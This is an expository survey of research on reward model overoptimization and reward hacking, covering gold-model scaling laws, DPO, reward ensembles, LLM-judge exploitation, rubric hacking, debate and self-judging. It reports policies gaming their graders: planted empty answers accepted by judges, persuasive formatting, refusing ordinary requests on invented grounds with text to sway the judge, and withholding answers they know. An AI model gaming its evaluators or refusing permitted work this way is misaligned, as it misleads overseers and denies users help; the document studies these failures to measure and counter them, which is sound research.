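To measure overoptimization, researchers must score a policy's answers throughout training with something more trustworthy than the reward model being optimized. Human labels are usually too expensive because accurate curves require so many. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers, and many later experiments follow this design.

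### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The gold model influenced the policy only through the proxy's training labels.

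The researchers optimized the policy against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates *n* answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to update the policy itself. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the original by the KL divergence between them, in nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats, 1,000 give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.

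As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, a sentence about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

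### The shape of the curve

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R* be the gain in gold score over the original policy, in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-n sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

A higher α means faster improvement at the start, and a higher β means that the gains erode sooner. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, but it also correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

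For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples and gives a gain of 1.25. Sixteen samples would already give a gain of 0.99, and 60,000 would give 1.16. The gain would disappear at *d* = 5, but the compute needed for sampling limits the damage, since reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples.

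Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already moved. Its curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from *d* = 4.5 to *d* = 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model could therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

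KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

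Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in proxy score is a gain in quality. That share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances, or half if the variances are equal. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the preference data, as when the proxy keeps rewarding length after added length has stopped improving answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to errors of this kind.

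### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results. In best-of-n sampling, both α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β makes the peak higher and moves it later.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed no clear formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons gave no benefit.

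Gao and colleagues found that a larger, more capable policy did not exploit the proxy reward model more than a smaller one. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, then repeated the comparison with a much larger proxy. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

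This comparison covers only two policy sizes, and both policies were far too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

Later evidence on policy size is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, with a weak LLM judge checking each answer against a rubric. As training went on, the judge credited more criteria that a reference panel rejected, and this problem grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.

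*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a different result with models trained to choose the better of two short stories. When the grader reasoned before answering, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating around training step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the grader answered without reasoning, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450.

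The 8-billion-parameter policy may have started exploiting the reasoning grader's weaknesses sooner. It may also have moved further from its starting point with each step, and if so, its peak could still come at a similar KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less per step than their smaller one.

### What a synthetic gold model hides

In these experiments, any error that the gold model shares with the proxy counts as quality. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since real labelers also make mistakes about what developers want. In an earlier experiment, for example, people rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

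For the riddle, heavy optimization against the proxy selected an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles from 30,000 samples. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

A shared error can also move the apparent peak. In the earlier example, the measured gain was *d*(1 − 0.2*d*), which peaked at 1.25 after about 1,400 samples. Suppose the gold model overrates optimized answers by 0.05*d*². The measured curve would still fit the formula perfectly, but the true gain would be *d*(1 − 0.25*d*), which peaks at 1.0 after about 150 samples. A researcher who stopped at the measured peak would record a gain of 1.25 when the true gain had already fallen to 0.94.

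The risk is greater when the gold model and the proxies are related. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the gold model, the graders and the policies. In one of the latter's settings, 94 percent of the stories from a policy's best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold model compared two stories at a time, so its verdicts could not reflect repetition across prompts.

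A second judge can partly check the main evaluator's ratings. In seven of eight settings, Raychev and colleagues' gold model gave higher ratings to policies whose grader had answered without reasoning. A larger Qwen3 judge then compared stories from two of those settings and preferred the same side in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Eisenstein and colleagues also added a second judge in their experiments on reward models with different pretraining seeds. Their main evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and the added judge had not.

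*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that synthetic labels are also unrealistically consistent. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time. A proxy trained on human labels therefore learns from noisier data than Gao and colleagues' proxies did, and it also learns any errors that people share.

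### Training directly on preferences

Developers can also skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An answer's implicit reward is how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the reference model is.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this doesn't prevent overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. For each they tried seven strengths of KL constraint and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, it typically peaked after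 only a quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The study therefore supports the rise and fall in win rates more strongly than it supports either exact formula.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, but they also found that larger reward models help, and a DPO policy serves as its own reward model, so making it larger improves both.

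Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't search for errors by writing new answers. Another explanation, from Rafailov and colleagues, is that preference data leaves much of the policy's behavior undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but also of one that almost always gives answer C, which nobody has evaluated.

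Smaller models also relied more on length as a shortcut. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not stop overoptimization. Since GPT-4 favored detailed answers on AlpacaEval, its win rates may understate the harm from excess length.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

If proxy reward models each have their own errors, disagreement among them can indicate that an answer's score is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with groups of five reward models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels from their seven-billion-parameter gold model to imitate human disagreement.

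They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting from the average a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose all five reward models give one answer a score of 1, while four give a second answer 2 and the fifth gives it −3. Both answers average 1. The second answer, on which the models disagree, gets −3 under the lowest-score rule. Its scores have a variance of 4, so it gets −1 if the penalty is half the variance. The first answer still gets 1 under either rule.

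In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while averaging still overoptimized when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced quality. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

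Coste and colleagues conclude that their method practically eliminates overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but they measured this against a synthetic gold model. Neither cautious rule penalizes an error that all five reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that errors in summary length persisted with their ensembles, as did the overuse of lists. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

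Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the gain. With β at 0.4 and *d* at 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first and that the distances add up.

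*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that, over repeated rounds of RLHF, reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to better gold scores than those with 70 million. The advantage was greatest when the researchers combined several reward models. New labels from the same source would still contain that source's systematic errors.

### How much optimization the data supports

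Gao and colleagues left open how the best attainable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If developers have *M* comparisons and allow a KL divergence of *K*, the best attainable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The derivation treats training as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution. When *n* is large, the expected quality of the best of *n* random answers grows only with √(log *n*). Since *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* answers, they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of 2*M*. The KL limit separately caps the gain at an amount that grows with √*K*, which matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

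The law implies steeply diminishing returns to more data. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log *M* by only about 40 percent. The law also suggests how far to optimize, since each tenfold increase in data supports about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Moving the policy further without more data adds risk and little benefit.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's highest gold score. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores, compared with 99.0 percent for log *M*, 80.3 percent for √*M*, and 57.1 percent for *M*. With clean labels, the advantage of √log *M* over log *M* was clearer for the larger proxies. With noisy labels,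 log *M* fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less certain.

This result supplements the earlier curves. It concerns the highest gain the data can support and doesn't predict how fast quality falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training policies against their proxies, and they took all their preference labels from the gold model.

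### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

Companies rarely publish details of grading errors in their production training, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one. After the company launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" rose 52 percent. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

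OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were or how often the words appeared.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI found many of these words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some of the model's own outputs had become training data, which could make a later model more likely to use the words before any new reward reinforced them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

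OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so developers added an instruction to suppress the metaphors in Codex, the company's coding agent.

The post doesn't say whether the grader was a reward model, an LLM judge or something else, so the case doesn't help compare types of feedback. It also doesn't establish that the policy anticipated its grader, since ordinary reinforcement of a rewarded phrase would produce the same pattern. Many of the original episodes may not have been divergent, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and mentioning a goblin might have suited that request. The case does show that a preference in one narrow reward can change a widely used model's behavior elsewhere and persist into its successor. A single case can't show how common these errors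 are, especially one discovered because the words were so easy to notice.

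## Reinforcement learning against language-model judges

An LLM judge may have dozens of flaws, but a policy trained against it may learn to exploit only one or two. To find out which, Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy on math problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Each judge's prompt included the correct answer, and the judge only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Most of the judges still accepted some answers that contained no mathematics.

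The policy almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers planted 14 patterns of this type in its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these rates across three versions of the policy. A pattern could therefore be rare in one version and common in another, while each judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

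They then ran the training 36 times with seven judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited a planted pattern in 12 of 21 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure at the start. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in only 2. The policy exploited nothing in the 12 runs on easy problems or in the three control runs on hard problems with no planted patterns.

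In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. Exposure again identified the first exploit every time. All these results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger policies may find flaws outside the 14 patterns.

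### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

GRPO's comparison of answers within a group can explain why easy problems were safe. In groups of eight, the judges that were open to exploitation initially accepted about 20 percent of answers to hard problems and 65 percent of answers to easy ones. If a judge accepts a share *q* of a group, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)), which is how strongly the update reinforces it. Rejected answers get a negative advantage:

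| | Hard problems (20% accepted) | Easy problems (65% accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | +1.87 | +0.69 |
| Rejected answer | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Average for a pattern accepted half the time | +0.70 | −0.29 |

On hard problems, most honest attempts fail, so a successful trick scores better than most of them and a failed trick scores little worse. On easy problems, the policy does better by solving them. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If it does, divergent episodes are most damaging on tasks that the policy can't yet do well.

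### Later exploits and more accurate judges

Blocking one exploit may only briefly delay exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs after making the judge reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later overtook the first one. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often. Long training may therefore favor the pattern the judge accepts most often, as long as the policy still writes it often enough for training to reinforce it.

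A feature can also spread because it accompanies good answers. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a chosen feature to a judge's score and found that exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began within 116 steps for features that were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. It took at least 460 steps for self-praise, whose odds of appearing were about half as high in successful answers. Training that improves answers may make some features more common and others rarer before the bonus has much effect. This explanation is tentative because only six runs led to exploitation.

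A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues used a judge fine-tuned to check math answers, which was 97.9 percent accurate, and the model it was built from, which was 93.3 percent accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60 percent of problems, but ordinary answers rarely contained these patterns, so they barely affected its accuracy.

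Within a model family, more capable judges seem to help against exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a trend in this direction, and in another study, weakening the judge made exploitation faster. Still, a developer who checks only average accuracy could miss a single severe flaw. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted one of Lyu and colleagues' empty patterns on 84.7 percent of problems but rejected nearly all the other patterns.

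### Errors that spread to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether a policy that learns a judge's error on one question repeats it on others. They ran 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies. The policies answered short factual questions from memory or said that they didn't know. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while declining to answer earned 0.5. Each policy was trained on 750 questions per run and then tested on other questions.

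Policies learned to exploit judges' errors about individual answers, but this mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted but had not learned a rule that worked on new questions.

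The judge's errors about a whole kind of question did spread to questions outside the training set. Llama knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, that didn't appear in training. After training against a strict judge based on Qwen3.5-9B, it declined to give 98 percent of those capitals. The training set included only twelve questions about the capitals of former states that Llama had answered correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers.

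The judge usually rated these answers as probably correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers it rated above 98 percent. They set the threshold this high because, at the default of 50 percent, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to decline.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions on the training questions and changed only those twelve. Llama then declined to name these shares of the former-state capitals it knew:

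| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | With a strict grader | With a grader as lenient as the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 90% |

The effect was weaker in the Qwen policy, where rejecting all twelve answers instead of none raised the share from 15 to 76 percent under the strict grader.

The twelve questions were divergent because declining to answer earned more than the correct answer. They made up only 1.6 percent of the training questions, but they changed the policy's behavior on a whole category. The number of divergent episodes can therefore be a poor guide to the harm they do, which also depends on whether they share a feature the policy can recognize.

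Llama could still name most of the capitals it had declined to give. When the researchers prevented it from declining, it answered correctly for 94 percent of them. The declining also generalized beyond the judges' own verdicts. Llama policies trained against four strict judges declined to give 62 to 95 percent of the capitals of former states that their own judge would have accepted.

Policies trained against strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies whose grader rejected correct answers at random. The strict judges changed which questions the policies declined without making them decline more often, so overall statistics would not have revealed the problem.

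Taking a strict majority vote of five judges did not help. The vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and policies trained against it withheld 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the former-state capitals they could have given. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. A more lenient majority rejected only two to four of the twelve, so it might have done less damage, but Yue and Vance did not train policies against it.

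Other kinds of graders can cause similar losses. On one dataset, the grader was a simple text match that rejected 37 to 39 percent of correct answers. These errors were spread across categories, and the policies learned to decline questions in general. Llama declined 70 percent of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy declining every question.

The study covers short factual questions, and both kinds of question that the policies learned to decline came from the same dataset. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' errors didn't cluster by category, so the researchers couldn't test whether the errors would spread.

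### Persuasive formatting in a SimpleQA evaluation

A policy that learns to give answers a certain form can also use that form on any other question. When Yue and Vance rewarded wrong answers for being long, the policy also wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs, and the effect was about two-thirds as large as in training.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident while Su was testing different mixtures of rewards. Su trained Qwen3-4B on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with the correct ones. Around step 400, the scores GPT-4o gave the policy began to rise sharply on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that was not part of training.

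At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the policy's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions as correct, up from 5.3 percent for the original model. The share of all answers that contained the reference answer fell from 8.0 percent to 6.7 percent. About 85 percent of the answers GPT-4o accepted did not contain the reference answer. Su's summary describes the 6.7 percent as a share of the accepted answers, but in the table it is a share of all answers.

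The policy had learned to write longer answers with more visible structure and invented background. GPT-4o gave 95 to 97 percent of the answers the same grade in five repeated gradings, so the error was systematic. To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o restructure the original model's answers without changing their content, which raised the share marked correct from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. The rewriting might have corrected a few answers, but the same restructuring lowered the trained policy's score on HotpotQA from 50.7 to 46.7 percent, apparently because the policy's formatting was already close to what the judge favored.

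This happened in one of 16 runs. Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a much shorter prompt and didn't see the behavior again in many later runs. The new prompt may have removed the weakness, or the original run may have been unlucky. Su didn't report repeating that run with the old prompt, so the case shows that such an exploit can arise by accident but not how often.

### Judges that reason before scoring

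*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to fool, using a design similar to the gold-model experiments. The large model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

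Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually overoptimized. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

The reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Policies trained against them also approached the maximum training score, but their gold scores kept rising, and rose rapidly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then inspected 100 answers from a Llama policy trained against a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request on invented grounds and added text to persuade the judge that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge gave these useless answers high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against the tactic.

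The tactic also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses different prompts and has GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a related tactic and scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts. o3, a much stronger model, scored 92.4 and 86.8 percent. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that the tactic would fool judges from every developer.

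The reasoning judges had learned partly by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, a four-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well, scoring 85.1 instead of 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, but policies trained against it showed ordinary overoptimization. Imitation probably passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the training judge could raise its gold score by fooling the gold judge in the same way.

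Agreement on fixed answers again poorly predicted the outcome of training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason had higher agreement with the gold judge (87.8) than the small reasoning judge did, yet policies trained against it ended with low gold scores. Giving it rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent overoptimization.

### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete rubrics

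Training with a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two problems. The researchers trained a Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met. They then checked how many of these a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected:

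| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Much of the apparent progress with the weak judge was therefore false, and the problem worsened during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

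The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A stronger judge of this type may therefore reduce the number of divergent episodes without changing the kinds of mistake a policy can exploit.

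The second problem remained even with the strong judge. On medical questions, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. A person who applied the same rubric faithfully would have rewarded much of this too. The panel may have its own biases when judging without a rubric, but its members agreed on the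 direction of the changes.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A shortcut for meeting one criterion therefore no longer raised the policy's score at every step.

GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge. Without criterion dropout, an eight-billion-parameter policy's gold score on new medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72 percent. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score averaged 30.1 percent over steps 400 to 600, compared with 28.2 percent without dropout.

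The benefit was larger on scientific questions, where the average rose from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. But the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping criteria slowed overoptimization but did not stop it, and it doesn't help with faults that no criterion mentions.

### Debate as a countermeasure

Another approach is to help the judge find mistakes. In *debate*, one model defends an answer, another criticizes it, and a judge decides who is right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The same policy played both roles and was rewarded for convincing the judge when it wrote solutions and for getting the judge to reject them when it acted as critic. The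 researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising as the policy's accuracy fell. The policy learned to add text that imitated the judge or a reviewer. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

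With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognizing correct answers, and the policy largely avoided these tactics. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an answer checker supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more in practice than the small gain at the peak, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

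The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote ever longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues believe that models trained through debate will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a concurrent study of debate training in which the policy's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

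The reward often affected behavior more than the instructions did. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the critics rarely did so late in training because they received more reward when the solution lost. When the researchers instead told the policy to give wrong answers, training overrode this instruction, and accuracy reached a similar peak.

Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts became unreliable fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the policy could also reply to the criticism. With both a critic and a reply, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and one criticism. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than in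 the ordinary setup without a critic.

Training the critic along with the policy seems important, since critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than those without debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training and found that it improved judges' verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, but not in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

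Even a critic with access to the truth may struggle to convince a judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic only for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly became good at classifying solutions itself. Their experiments covered only math, and a weak judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive on open-ended tasks, where criticisms are harder to check.

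## Training against a judge from the same model or family

If shared origin makes a judge easier to exploit, the effect should be strongest when a model grades its own work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. They started with 23 human-written essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators scored every version with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round.

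A second GPT-3.5 judge, which received only the current essay, gave scores close to the human ones, so sharing a model was not enough to cause the inflation. The inflation was clear when the author and judge both received one earlier round, and larger when both received three. When one received one round and the other received three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 inflated its scores less.

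Pan and colleagues suspect that the model misjudges essays in the same way both as author and as judge. But they never paired an author with a judge based on a different model, so an unrelated judge that saw the same exchange might have inflated its scores too. The experiment also left the model's parameters unchanged.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model answered each grade-school math problem four times and judged its answers without seeing the correct one. Direct preference optimization then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by 3 points and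 left the gap between the two shares almost unchanged, so the judge's verdicts caused the gap to widen.

The accepted wrong answers contained no obvious tricks. They were somewhat shorter than before training and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

Zhou chose conditions that make exploitation easy. The policy had to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. If the policy is right on a share *a* of problems, and the judge accepts a share *f* of its wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of its right ones, then:

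pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

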